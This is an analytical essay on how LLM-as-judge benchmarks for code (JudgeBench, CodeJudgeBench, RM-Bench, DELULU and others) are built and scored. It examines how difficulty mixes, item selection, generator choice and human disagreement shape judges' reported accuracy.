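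Jiang and colleagues' stricter test, which uses five programs per problem, supports the same conclusion. All 17 judges did better on Claude-3.7-Sonnet's programs than on Gemini-2.5-Pro's, even though Claude's sets contain more wrong programs on average and so give judges more chances to make a mistake. As a judge, Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 82% on Claude's sets and 42% on its own.

Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored much lower on JudgeBench when judging its own work, but there is less sign of such a penalty here. Claude-3.7-Sonnet does better on its own pairs than on those from either Gemini model. Gemini-2.5-Pro does worst on its own pairs, but most other judges also do worst on those pairs, and it still comes second out of the 12. No judge in the comparison wrote more than about 20% of the code-generation pairs, so even a 19-point penalty on its own pairs would lower its overall score by only about four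 points.

### What the splits by generator leave open

Gemini-2.5-Pro's mistakes may well be subtler than Claude-3.7-Sonnet's, but the two sets also contain different problems. If Gemini-2.5-Pro is the stronger programmer, many problems on which Claude-3.7-Sonnet gives mixed results are too easy for it and drop out of its set, and harder ones replace them. The pool is large enough that the two sets may have no problems in common.

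A fairer test would use only problems for which each generator had produced both a correct and an incorrect program. The judge would see one such pair from each generator, so the choice of problems could not explain any remaining difference in its scores. The test would still not completely isolate the effect of the mistakes, because the correct programs would differ too. A correct solution that uses an unusual algorithm can be hard to recognise as correct, even beside a fairly obvious failure.

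Style could also explain the gap. Claude-3.7-Sonnet usually returned only code, while the Gemini models added explanations, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that coding style or formatting may influence judges. The explanations and comments are an unlikely cause, because when the researchers removed both, the average gap for the 12 judges grew from 14 points to 18. QwQ-32B then scored 87% on Claude's pairs and 63% on Gemini-2.5-Pro's, slightly further apart than before. Variable names, program structure and choice of algorithm remained, so these aspects of style could still contribute to the gap.

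Stronger generators do not always produce harder pairs. Jiang and colleagues used the strongest judges' verdicts to rate difficulty, and classed 53% of Gemini-2.5-Pro's pairs as hard, compared with 22% of Claude-3.7-Sonnet's. But they also classed 40% of the pairs from Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, as hard, and only 33% of those from Claude-4-Opus. Each of the three Claude generators had a smaller share of hard pairs than any of the other four generators. Difficulty seems to depend on how a family of models writes code, or on the settings used to sample it, as well as on the generator's ability.

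### Varying the problem and the generator separately

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to separating these effects, although it doesn't cover programming. It tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using each as both a generator and a judge. The models were given 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 general-knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language, and every model answered each one 64 times.

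They measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate of all 15 models on it, so the measure did not depend on any one generator. They measured a generator's strength by its own success rate over the whole set. To test the judges, they normally took eight of a generator's answers to each problem, four right and four wrong, and asked the judge to accept or reject each one separately.

On harder problems, judges rejected correct answers more often, but how well they caught wrong ones did not change consistently. When the answers came from stronger generators, judges missed many more of the wrong answers and were only slightly better at recognising correct ones.

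Both effects would lower the score on a benchmark of pairs. Let a be the chance that a judge accepts the correct answer and b the chance that it rejects the wrong one. Suppose it assesses the two answers independently and tosses a coin when it accepts both or rejects both. It then picks the correct answer with probability

ab + ½[a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b] = (a + b)/2

If a is 90% and b is 70%, the judge gets 80% of the pairs right. The score would fall to 70% if a stronger generator reduced b to 50%, or if harder problems reduced a to 70%. Readers could not tell from the final score which had happened. Real pairwise judges compare the answers directly, so the formula is only a guide, but pairwise benchmarks do lose this distinction.

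Zhou and colleagues also found that a better problem-solver is not always a better judge. On easy problems, greater problem-solving ability made little difference to judging. On medium problems, judging improved steadily with the judge's ability to solve them, while on hard problems it improved only once that ability passed a threshold. This is consistent with benchmarks becoming less able to distinguish between models once the judges are much stronger than the generator.

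In one example of the generator effect, GPT-4o found errors by Gemma2-9B easier to catch than errors by the larger Gemma2-27B. Gemma2-9B normally solves fewer problems, but when GPT-4o filtered both models' answers and discarded those it thought were wrong, the gap between them shrank by 75.7%.

These results support Jiang and colleagues' explanation, though they do not prove it for code. Zhou and colleagues expect the same patterns wherever correctness can be checked reliably. But most of their tasks have a short final answer, whereas a program has to work on every valid input.

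### Can a model judge what it can solve?

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the problems in JudgeBench, then compared the results with the models' scores as judges. On the coding problems, all four were better at solving than at judging, though one might expect a model that can solve a problem to recognise someone else's correct solution.

| Model | Solved the problem | Judged the pair correctly | Expected judging score |
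|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 88% | 64% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 60% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 67% | 50% | 75% |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 64% | 26% | 73% |

The last column estimates each model's score as a judge, assuming it judges correctly whenever it can solve the problem and otherwise guesses at random in each order. Such guessing earns credit a quarter of the time under JudgeBench's both-orders rule. The judges score between 21 and 47 points below this estimate. GPT-4o solved six more problems than it judged correctly, which could be luck with only 42 problems. Gemini-1.5-Pro solved 16 more, and all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly.

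The relationship reverses in mathematics, where GPT-4o solved 59% of the problems but judged 75% of the pairs correctly. Tan and colleagues conclude that logical errors in mathematics are generally easier to identify than errors in code. This is probably partly because a judge that works out that the answer is 12 can look for the response that ends in 12. A judge that has written a correct program can't compare it with two others as easily, because correct programs may look completely different. It has to work out whether each candidate would behave the same way on inputs it hasn't seen.

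*Hard2Verify* (2025) also found judging easier than solving, on open-ended problems in advanced mathematics. Three models wrote solutions, and human annotators marked each step as right or wrong. Each model then checked its own steps. On all but a few problems, the share of steps a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly.

However, this comparison uses a low baseline. A judge that approved every step would agree with the annotators on exactly the steps that were right, so its judging score would equal the model's solving score. The result therefore shows that the models did better than blanket approval, but not that they could reliably find the errors. It is weak evidence against the pattern Tan and colleagues found for code.

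The four models in the experiment did not use long reasoning, which may explain much of the shortfall. But o3-mini, a reasoning model, got all 42 pairs right at its highest setting. Tracing two programs by hand takes many steps, and a model that stops after a short comparison may never reach the input where the programs differ.

### Code generation, repair and test writing

CodeJudgeBench also includes two tasks that JudgeBench lacks. They cannot have caused the drop in scores from JudgeBench, because the comparison of six judges used only code-generation pairs. But they show how the difficulty changes when a judge has more or less information.

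For code repair, Jiang and colleagues gave a generator one of its failed programs and the error message from the failed test, and asked for a corrected version. The judge receives the problem, the failed program, the error message and two attempted repairs. For test writing, the generator received a problem and an input and had to predict the correct output. The judge receives two of these tests, each with a different input, but no program, and must decide which test has the correct output.

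| Judge | Code generation | Code repair | Test writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 79% | 83% | 77% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 77% | 77% | 70% |
| QwQ-32B | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 76% | 81% | 72% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 66% | 71% | 66% |
| Average of 26 judges | 67% | 68% | 62% |

Repair is slightly easier than generation for most of these judges, even though every repair starts from a program that failed. Jiang and colleagues point to the extra context, since the error message describes at least one failure and the judge can check whether each repair fixes it. They also suggest that models' training data includes more code generation and repair than test writing.

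The mix of generators may contribute to the difference between repair and generation scores. Claude-3.7-Sonnet, whose pairs are relatively easy to judge, supplied 36% of the repair pairs but only 15% of the generation pairs. If code generation is restricted to the original three generators, Claude's share rises to 32%, but Gemini-2.5-Pro still scores lower on generation than on repair, at about 81% versus 85%.

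Not every judge scores higher on repair than on code generation. The reward model AceCodeRM-7B gets 54% on code generation, 46% on repair and 59% on test writing. A score below 50% suggests that the model rewards some feature of the wrong repairs. Jiang and colleagues' explanation that extra context helps evidently applies only to judges that can use the context.

Test writing removes most of the shortcuts. Because the two tests have different inputs, a judge cannot compare their outputs directly, and it has no code to check for bugs. To judge reliably, it has to work out the correct output for at least one input, which is close to solving the problem by hand. Several judges without long reasoning, including Skywork-Critic-70B and Prometheus-14B, score about 49% on this task, no better than guessing.

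## How does the mix of easy and hard pairs set the average?

Jiang and colleagues give separate scores for each difficulty level of CodeJudgeBench, which makes it simple to calculate how much a judge's average depends on the difficulty mix. Gemini-2.5-Pro gets 98.85% of the 694 easy code-generation pairs right, 90.00% of the 580 medium ones and 62.24% of the 829 hard ones. Weighting each score by its number of pairs gives the published result:

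(694 × 98.85 + 580 × 90.00 + 829 × 62.24) / 2,103 = 81.98

With 60% easy, 30% medium and 10% hard pairs, the same judge would score

0.6 × 98.85 + 0.3 × 90.00 + 0.1 × 62.24 = 92.5

The table repeats the calculation for all six judges in the comparison of three benchmarks.

| Judge | Easy | Medium | Hard | Published mix | 60/30/10 mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 98.9% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 82.0% | 92.5% |
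| Claude-4-Sonnet | 98.6% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 79.2% | 91.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 96.9% | 85.1% | 55.1% | 77.2% | 89.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.1% | 89.7% | 49.3% | 76.9% | 91.3% |
| Claude-4-Opus | 97.1% | 84.9% | 51.8% | 75.9% | 88.9% |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 89.9% | 71.2% | 43.2% | 66.3% | 79.6% |

The average rises from 76% to 89%, which closes about two-thirds of the gap to JudgeBench. QwQ-32B also overtakes Gemini-2.5-Flash and nearly matches Claude-4-Sonnet, because it is the best of the six on easy pairs and the second worst on hard ones.

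A different mix could account for the whole drop. On CodeJudgeBench's easy pairs, the six judges average 96.8%, slightly above their 95.3% on JudgeBench. A mix of 88% easy pairs, 12% medium ones and no hard ones would give the same average as JudgeBench. But this explains the drop only if the difficulty levels reflect the pairs themselves, and CodeJudgeBench bases the levels on the judges' own results.

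### Who decides which pairs are hard?

Jiang and colleagues set the difficulty levels using only the strongest judges' verdicts, because a weak judge gets about half of all pairs right by guessing. Gemini-2.5-Pro, the top scorer, was presumably one of those judges, so its score on the hard pairs is low partly because its failures helped put those pairs in the hard group.

Grouping pairs by how many judges get them right can produce large gaps in scores even when every pair is equally difficult. Suppose five judges each have a 75% chance of getting any pair right, independently of one another. Call a pair easy if all five get it right, medium if four do and hard if three or fewer do. About 24% of the pairs will be easy, 40% medium and 37% hard. The judges will average 100% on the easy pairs, 80% on the medium ones and 53% on the hard ones, which looks much like the real results. If the same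 judges assessed every pair again, they would average 75% in all three groups.

The real difficulty levels can't be pure luck. Gemini-2.0-Flash scores 53% overall, so it is unlikely to have helped set the levels, yet it gets 62% of the easy pairs right and 43% of the hard ones. If luck alone had sorted the pairs, it would score about 53% at every level. Some of the difference therefore comes from the pairs themselves, but the published scores exaggerate the gap between easy and hard pairs for the judges that set the levels. Pairs with wrong labels also tend to end up in the hard group, because judges that assess them correctly are marked wrong.

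The levels are not comparable between tasks either. Gemini-2.5-Pro scores lower on test writing (79.5%) than on code generation (82.0%) because 59% of the test-writing pairs are in the hard group, compared with 39% of the code-generation pairs. On the hard pairs, it scores 69% for test writing and 62% for code generation, and on the easy and medium pairs its scores for the two tasks are within about a point of each other. If test writing had the same mix of pairs as code generation, Gemini-2.5-Pro's test-writing score would rise to 84.3%, above its score for code generation.

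Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and the usual advice is to compare matching groups. That is not possible here, because "hard" test-writing pairs and "hard" code-generation pairs have nothing in common except that strong judges often failed on them. A measure of difficulty that doesn't use the judges' verdicts would help. One candidate is the average success rate of many models at solving the problem, which Zhou and colleagues used for mathematics and reasoning, although it would miss pairs that are hard to judge because the two programs look alike.

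### Why do so many judges score below 50%?

On the hard code-generation pairs, 21 of the 26 judges score below 50%, the average expected from random guessing. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1, scores lowest. It gets 95% of the easy pairs right and 37% of the hard ones. If the 829 hard pairs were independent, a judge that guessed would rarely score below about 46%.

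Bad luck in sorting the pairs by difficulty can explain a low score only for a judge whose answers were used in the sorting. Any other judge would still get about half of the hard pairs right by guessing. To score well below half, it has to prefer the same wrong programs as the judges used in the sorting, or the answer key has to be wrong.

Wrong labels alone could bring R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's score on the hard pairs down to 37% only if they were very common. If the judge guesses on every correctly labelled hard pair, at least 27% of the hard pairs would need reversed labels, with the correct program marked as wrong and the incorrect one marked as right. A weak test suite usually causes a different error. It lets a faulty program pass, so both programs in the pair are wrong. Such pairs pull a guessing judge's score towards 50%, though they can pull it lower if the judge prefers the same wrong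 programs as the stronger judges.

Shared mistakes are the more likely cause. The five lowest scores on the hard pairs, from 37% to 40%, come from two R1-Distill-Qwen models and three models made by training those two further. These models probably inherited the same reasoning habits. Judges that mostly guess have few consistent mistakes in common with other judges, and they score higher on the hard pairs than this family does. For example, Gemini-2.0-Flash beats R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by seven points on those pairs, even though it scores 14 points lower overall.

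A judge can be misled even where the labels are probably sound. The reward model AceCodeRM-7B scores 37% on the code-repair pairs that Jiang and colleagues call easy, which the strongest judges nearly always get right. It scores 46% on the medium pairs and 51% on the hard ones, the reverse of the usual order. Something about the wrong repairs in the easy group evidently leads the model to rate them above the correct ones.

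Other evidence suggests that code can mislead judges systematically. As noted earlier, variable names and misleading comments can sway them, and *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) found that judges remained biased even when the prompt told them to write test cases before scoring. Subtle bugs plausibly mislead weaker judges on the hard pairs too, though nobody can tell from the scores how much of the shortfall comes from bugs and how much from labels. Running more tests on the pairs that nearly every judge fails would help separate the two.

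### Difficulty set in advance

RM-Bench has easy and hard levels too, but they depend on how the responses look. Liu and colleagues arrange the nine style pairings for each prompt in a matrix, where Markdown means formatting such as headings and bold type:

| | Incorrect: terse | Incorrect: detailed | Incorrect: detailed with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct: terse** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
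| **Correct: detailed** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct: detailed with Markdown** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Easy accuracy is the average accuracy on the three comparisons in which the correct response has the more elaborate style. Normal accuracy is the average for the three in which the styles match, and hard accuracy is the average for the three in which the incorrect response is more elaborate. The overall score is the average of all nine. All three levels use the same 228 coding prompts, so a difference between levels can't come from harder problems.

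The table shows four models' results on code. The last two are Tulu chat models that Liu and colleagues used as reward models. One was trained on HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences between chatbot responses, and the other on votes from the comparison site Chatbot Arena.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 69% | 61% | 49% | 59% |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 76% | 57% | 31% | 54% |
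| Tulu, trained on HH-RLHF | 46% | 53% | 57% | 52% |
| Tulu, trained on Chatbot Arena | 85% | 49% | 18% | 51% |

A model that ignored correctness and always chose the more elaborate response would score 100% on easy comparisons, about 50% on normal ones and 0% on hard ones. Its average would be 50%, the same as random guessing. The Chatbot Arena model comes fairly close to this pattern. Its overall score of 51% doesn't show its strong preference for elaborate responses, so the three separate scores are more informative than their average.

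Here a score below 50% is much easier to interpret than in CodeJudgeBench. Skywork scores 31% on hard comparisons but 76% on easy ones. If wrong labels caused the low score, the other would be low too, because the underlying answers are the same. The HH-RLHF model has the opposite preference and does better when the incorrect response is the elaborate one, so the comparisons Liu and colleagues call "hard" are its easiest.

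The average still depends on the mix chosen. It weights each level by one third, which probably gives mismatched styles too much weight for code. Liu and colleagues note that language models tend to format code consistently, and they use normal accuracy when comparing reward models' code scores with the performance of the chat models trained on them. Using normal accuracy instead of the average raises Skywork's score by only two points, while using only the easy comparisons would raise it by 21.

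### Collecting the items that judges get wrong

Some benchmark builders go further and keep only items that at least one model has failed. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) does this with 1,951 items in seven programming languages. Each item has a source file with a gap, the real code that fills it, and a fake version with one invented element. The fake may call a method that doesn't exist, pass an argument that the function doesn't accept, use an undefined variable or import a non-existent module.

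They began with code from GitHub and had Claude Sonnet write the fakes, about 10,000 of each type per round. Four judges (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2-Codex and GLM-4.7) then saw the real and the fake code separately and accepted or rejected each. The researchers grouped the judges' written reasoning on the items they had got wrong, searched for similar code and started another round. After three rounds they gave every item a difficulty score:

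d = (number of judges that accepted the fake) + ½ × (number that rejected the real code)

They kept items with a score of at least 1, meaning that at least one judge had accepted the fake. About 58% of the items in the first round's pool met this standard. They then ran both versions of each remaining file and kept an item only if the real code ran and the fake caused the expected type of error. Finally, three software engineers reviewed the remaining 1,957 items, removed six and edited 207.

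A judge gets credit for an item only if it accepts the real code and rejects the fake, so a coin-flipping judge would average 25%. GPT-5.2-Codex helped to select the items and later took the finished test:

| Invented element | First round | Third round | Released benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import | 56% | 59% | 75% |
| Method | 77% | 67% | 93% |
| Argument | 65% | 64% | 87% |
| Variable | 90% | 89% | 96% |

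The search for harder items worked unevenly. Erfanian and colleagues write that the average across the four judges fell in every round, but the simple mean of their published scores falls from 56% to 50%, then rises to 54%. More surprisingly, GPT-5.2-Codex scores 88% on the released benchmark, compared with a mean of 72% in the first round, even though the researchers had since discarded the items that were too easy to fool any judge.

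Erfanian and colleagues point out that the early scores understate the judges' ability, because some of the supposed fakes were valid code. A judge that accepted one was right, but the provisional label marked it wrong, and this counted as evidence that the item was difficult. The researchers removed those items by running the code. They also had to drop about 95% of the files they had collected, because those files depended on others in the same project, and a standalone file is probably easier to judge. Many items may also have qualified only because GLM-4.7, by far the weakest of the four judges, misjudged them.

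Choosing items because a model failed on them also makes judges harder to compare. Claude-4.5-Opus leads on the released benchmark with 92%, four points ahead of GPT-5.2-Codex. But the benchmark includes some items because GPT-5.2-Codex failed on them and none because Claude-4.5-Opus did, which could account for part of the gap.

### What happens on the next attempt?

Scores on items that a model once failed tend to rise even if the model stays the same. Suppose that a judge always fails 5% of a set of items and gets each of the others right 90% of the time. On a first run it fails 14.5% of the items: the 5% it always fails and another 9.5% it misses by chance. If a benchmark is built from these failures, the judge's starting score is 0%, even though it always fails only about a third of the benchmark's items. On a second run, it gets 90% of the chance misses right and scores 59%.

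Selecting items that any one of several models missed is a weaker filter still. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used it to build a test of elementary questions, with text and images but no code judging. An initial question qualified if five models, trying it four times each, made at least one error. If each of the 20 attempts independently had a 95% chance of being correct, the question would still qualify 64% of the time.

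Faulty questions also passed this filter. After removing questions that too few people could solve, Kelly and colleagues had 251 families, each with a question and its close variants. An audit then removed 115 of these families for ambiguous wording, wrong answers, unreliable grading or variants that changed the task. Without the audit, they would have made up nearly half of the benchmark, and some of its apparent difficulty would have been unrelated to the models' abilities.

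The 544 remaining questions were not very hard even for the models that had helped select them. GPT-5.5 answered 84.5% correctly on a single try, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the lowest scorer of the original five with published results, answered 60% correctly. The five best models in the November 2026 results answered between 96% and 98% correctly. All five came out after Kelly and colleagues finished collecting questions in July.

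The questions that remain difficult are fairly consistent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the top scorer, has an estimated 97.5% chance of answering a question correctly on all four attempts and a 97.9% chance of doing so at least once, so it fails on almost the same 2% of questions every time. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the 18 models in the main comparison, the figures are 53% and 84%, so many of its failures would disappear on another attempt. The models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 failed on the same variant, while the other three variants caused few errors.

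Choosing items that models fail is most likely to keep a benchmark hard when several unrelated models fail each item repeatedly and someone has confirmed the answer without relying on a model. It also helps if the failures have a common cause that more reasoning doesn't fix. In *Humanity's First Exam*, 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images, and extra reasoning helped much less with those questions than with text. Fake imports may be similar in code, since recognising one requires knowing which packages exist. They were the hardest type for five of the eight judges that took the finished DELULU test, including the two strongest. This difficulty would probably disappear if the judge could look the package up.

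CodeJudgeBench is less exposed to this problem than the other two benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues chose its pairs by whether the generator's programs passed the tests, and used the judges' failures only afterwards to set the difficulty levels. Gemini-2.5-Pro's overall score of 82% should therefore stay about the same if it judges all the pairs again. Its 62% on the hard pairs would probably rise, and its 99% on the easy ones would probably fall slightly. A separate benchmark made from the 829 hard pairs would seem much harder at first, but scores would partly recover on a second run.

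## Do some newer benchmarks ask a different question?

JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench both use tests to decide which program in a pair is correct, so a different question cannot explain the drop in scores between them. In several other recent benchmarks, the judge has to pick the program that is faster, safer, easier to maintain or more popular with developers. If a judge scores 95% on JudgeBench and 65% on one of these, the lower score may not mean it is worse at finding bugs.

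*Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (2024) had already separated these qualities in CodePrefBench, a set of 1,364 comparisons with sections for correctness, efficiency, security and human preference. It determined most of the answers by running the programs or scanning them for known faults. For the preference section, 18 developers compared the pairs.

### Faster, safer, easier to read

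When a benchmark asks which of two programs is more efficient, both may pass every test, so asking which one is correct would not distinguish them. Correctness is also a poor guide to speed. *PerfArena* (2026) found that models equally good at writing correct code differ in how efficient their code is. It also cites evidence that the relative efficiency of human and LLM solutions can change with the hardware, so the right answer to an efficiency item may depend on the machine.

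Themis-CodeRewardBench has five criteria, and Paul and colleagues report a score for each. The table compares two existing reward models with their own Themis-RM-32B.

| Criterion | Pairs | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Nemotron-70B | Themis-RM-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4,778 | 87.25% | 88.76% | 94.27% |
| Execution efficiency | 1,309 | 64.63% | 61.30% | 84.95% |
| Memory efficiency | 289 | 71.63% | 66.44% | 95.16% |
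| Readability and maintainability | 1,499 | 75.05% | 65.78% | 87.59% |
| Security | 991 | 74.97% | 73.26% | 94.55% |
| All pairs | 8,866 | 79.97% | 78.39% | 91.82% |

The Skywork model scores 23 points lower on execution efficiency than on correctness. Its overall score is seven points below its correctness score, so anyone who compared the overall score with one from an older correctness benchmark would see a drop that comes entirely from the added criteria.

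Themis-RM-32B's score drops only nine points between the same two criteria, which suggests that much of Skywork's difficulty comes from its training. Paul and colleagues tested this more directly by training versions of their 8-billion-parameter model on a single criterion each.

| Training pairs | Score on correctness | Score on execution efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 90.31% | 58.76% |
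| Execution efficiency only | 74.91% | 82.67% |
| All five criteria | 91.75% | 83.65% |

The model trained only on correctness scores much lower on efficiency, and the model trained only on efficiency scores lower on correctness. If efficiency were simply harder to judge, both models would score lower on it. It may still be somewhat harder inherently, since the model trained on everything scores eight points lower on efficiency than on correctness.

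A model could also fail because the prompt doesn't say which quality to judge, though this seems to matter less than the training pairs. Paul and colleagues normally name the criterion in the prompt, but a version of their model trained on all five criteria without such prompts still scored 81% on execution efficiency.

Part of what Themis learned may be specific to GitHub commits like those in its training data. Themis-RM-32B scores 90% on the readability commits but only 59%, slightly better than guessing, on 128 maintainability fixes from another dataset, NoFunEval. Security looks more encouraging, as it scores 96% on CodePrefBench's security pairs, which come from a different source, compared with 66% for Skywork.

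Some of the lowest scores have a simpler cause. R3-Qwen3-14B, a reward model that writes out its ratings as text, gets 57% on correctness and 25% on readability. Paul and colleagues attribute these results to the coarse scale on which such models rate code, which presumably leads to many ties.

All of these results come from reward models. A reasoning judge's score might drop less when the criterion changes if the judge is told to look for the faster program.

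### What developers choose

Preference benchmarks differ even more from JudgeBench, because a person's choice can reflect several qualities at once. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges on about 500 pairs from each of three kinds of coding work. In code completion, a developer chose between two suggestions for the code at the cursor. In instructed editing, the developer highlighted some code, described a change and chose between two edits. In chat, the developer chose between two answers to a coding request.

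To get a human baseline, they had annotators look at 30 examples of each kind and compared the majority's choice with the original developer's.

| Kind of work | Best judge, contradictory verdicts dropped | Best judge, all pairs | Annotators' agreement with the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | 68% | 61% | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Instructed editing | 56% | 47% | 67% (20 of 30) |
| Chat | 67% | 58% | 70% (21 of 30) |

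The human figures are rough. With 30 examples, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 93% for completion, 49% to 81% for editing and 52% to 83% for chat. People probably do better than the judges on completion, but the sample is too small to show much about editing or chat.

The scoring rule also matters. Contradictory verdicts apparently count as wrong in the scores for all pairs, since some judges fall below 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 scores 56% on all completion pairs and 68% on those where its two verdicts agree, so they agree on about 82% of the pairs. If the rest are all contradictions, its order-averaged accuracy is about 65%. That is still 18 points below 83%, compared with 28 when contradictions count as wrong.

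Mittal and colleagues then looked for why the judges and developers disagreed. They had an LLM compare the two responses in each pair on qualities such as clarity and error handling. They fitted one logistic regression to predict the developers' choices from these ratings and another for each judge's choices, then compared the weights. The weights differed significantly for eight qualities. In completion, judges gave more weight than developers to whether the code was logically right and less to whether it was explicit and clear. In chat, judges tended to choose longer explanations, while developers tended to choose shorter ones.

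One completion pair concerned a function that counts, for each day, how many days in a row a stock's price had been no higher than on that day. One suggestion set the first day's value explicitly, and the other handled every day in the same loop. Five of the eight judges that gave consistent verdicts preferred the single loop, but the developer chose the explicit version. Giving the most weight to whether code works helps a judge's score on JudgeBench but can lower it on a preference benchmark.

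Mittal and colleagues also report that scores on established judge benchmarks, including JudgeBench's coding pairs, only weakly predict these results. The JudgeBench evidence is thin because they list coding scores for only four of the models, and the 45% they give for GPT-5 mini is hard to reconcile with o3-mini getting all 42 pairs right.

### When the judge sees less than the voter

*BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a site that runs two models' code side by side and lets visitors try the results before voting. About 4,700 of these votes were made into the BigCodeReward benchmark. Most LLM judges agreed with the voters more often when they received execution results, such as screenshots, along with the code. A judge that reads only the code may therefore score lower because the voters saw results that it couldn't.

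Web pages pose a similar problem. For *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected 654 pairs of web pages and applications and had two experts label each pair after trying both versions. Human evaluators matched the labels 84.6% of the time. The best judge, GPT-4.1, reached 70.3% when given the code and screenshots of the opening page. Agents that could click through the pages did no better. The best reached 60.6%, because mistakes in planning and carrying out the checks added up.

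Random guessing also gives a different baseline for these percentages. Because the labels include 109 ties, a judge that picks a winner at random and never calls a tie would score about 42%. A judge that never called a tie would score only 83% even if it picked the right winner in every other case.

Annotators agreed more often when they had detailed criteria. Two experts who relabelled 100 pairs without such criteria agreed on 65% of them. With a checklist of yes-or-no tests written for each request, annotators agreed on 92% of a sample of 50. Most of the disagreement without the checklist was about ties, and when ties were excluded, agreement was 91%. Li and colleagues used the checklists for the final labels, which made the labels more consistent but also narrowed the question from "which do you prefer?" to "which meets more of these requirements?"

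Judges can agree with people quite well when they score single completions instead of choosing between two. *DevBench* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash score code completions for relevance and helpfulness, and compared its scores with the average of three annotators' scores on 450 completions. The rank correlation was 0.81, with large disagreements in 11% of cases. This is compatible with the weaker results on pairs. The sample deliberately covered the full range of scores, so it included plainly good and bad completions, while a developer choosing between two suggestions may be looking at two reasonable ones.

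### Why human disagreement limits the score

Suppose that 80% of developers would choose program A over program B, and the benchmark records the choice of one developer picked at random. A judge that always predicts the popular choice will match the label 80% of the time, and no judge can do better without knowing who voted. In general, if a share q of developers prefers A, the highest expected accuracy on that pair is

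max(q, 1 − q)

The benchmark's ceiling is the average of this value over all pairs. On a correctness benchmark, however, a perfect judge scores 100% if every label is right, even on bugs that most developers would miss.

Agreement between two people is usually lower than the ceiling. In the example, two randomly chosen developers agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%. A judge that predicts the popular choice could therefore agree with individual developers more often than they agree with one another. Using the majority vote of three developers as the label raises the ceiling to about 90%, because a majority vote is more likely than one person to match the popular choice.

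*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in three software-engineering datasets. They contain 1,163 code summaries with three ratings each, 400 commit messages with six ratings each, and 124 code snippets with nine readability ratings each. None of the datasets concerns correctness. Raters often disagreed. On how well a commit message explains why a change was made, half of the messages received ratings at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

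They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. On the most contested summaries, where all three people rated content coverage differently, their agreement with each other was close to 0. GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median rating was between 0.41 and 0.45, which makes it look better than the people.

That comparison is unfair in two ways. GPT-4-turbo only had to match the median, which is more stable than an individual's rating. The researchers had also selected these summaries because the human raters disagreed on them, which guarantees a low human score. To test the effect of selection, He and colleagues put one of the human raters in the judge's place and used the other two to decide which summaries were contested. That rater appeared to lead by 0.48 on summaries of Java code and 0.39 on Python. GPT-4-turbo's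 lead on the same summaries was smaller, at 0.26 and 0.30.

Disagreement among the human raters does not explain all of the judges' shortfall. On the Java summaries where all three raters gave the same rating for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with them was only 0.63. On each full dataset, the best judge from the original research scored lower than a human rater did when compared with the rest of the panel in the same way. He and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 with the original prompts and found that they were not consistently better than the older judges, though those prompts may not suit newer models.

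### Passing the tests and getting merged

A change to a real project has to pass its tests and also satisfy its maintainers. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues from open-source Python projects, uses tests to grade AI agents' patches. Four maintainers of three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions.

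The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. When their acceptance rate for AI patches is scaled so that 68% counts as 100%, it is on average 24 percentage points below the share of AI patches that passed the tests. Without this adjustment, the gap is 35 points.

This was a test of agents that write code, but the result also matters for judges. A judge that predicted the test results perfectly would still approve many patches that a maintainer would reject. If a benchmark used the maintainers' decisions as its labels, that judge would score lower even though it predicted tests just as well.

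However, only part of the 24 points comes from different standards. Some rejected patches had poor style or did not follow the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the issue, and better tests might have caught those. Unlike most human contributors, the agents also had no chance to respond to a review. They dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer agents may produce more acceptable patches.

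### Which benchmarks belong beside JudgeBench?

A fair comparison with JudgeBench's coding pairs requires a benchmark in which the judge sees two programs for the same task and has to pick the one that works.

| Benchmark or section | Basis of the right answer | Comparable with JudgeBench's coding pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| CodeJudgeBench, code generation | Unit tests | Yes, under the same scoring rule |
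| CodeJudgeBench, code repair | Unit tests | Mostly, but the judge also sees a failed program and its error message |
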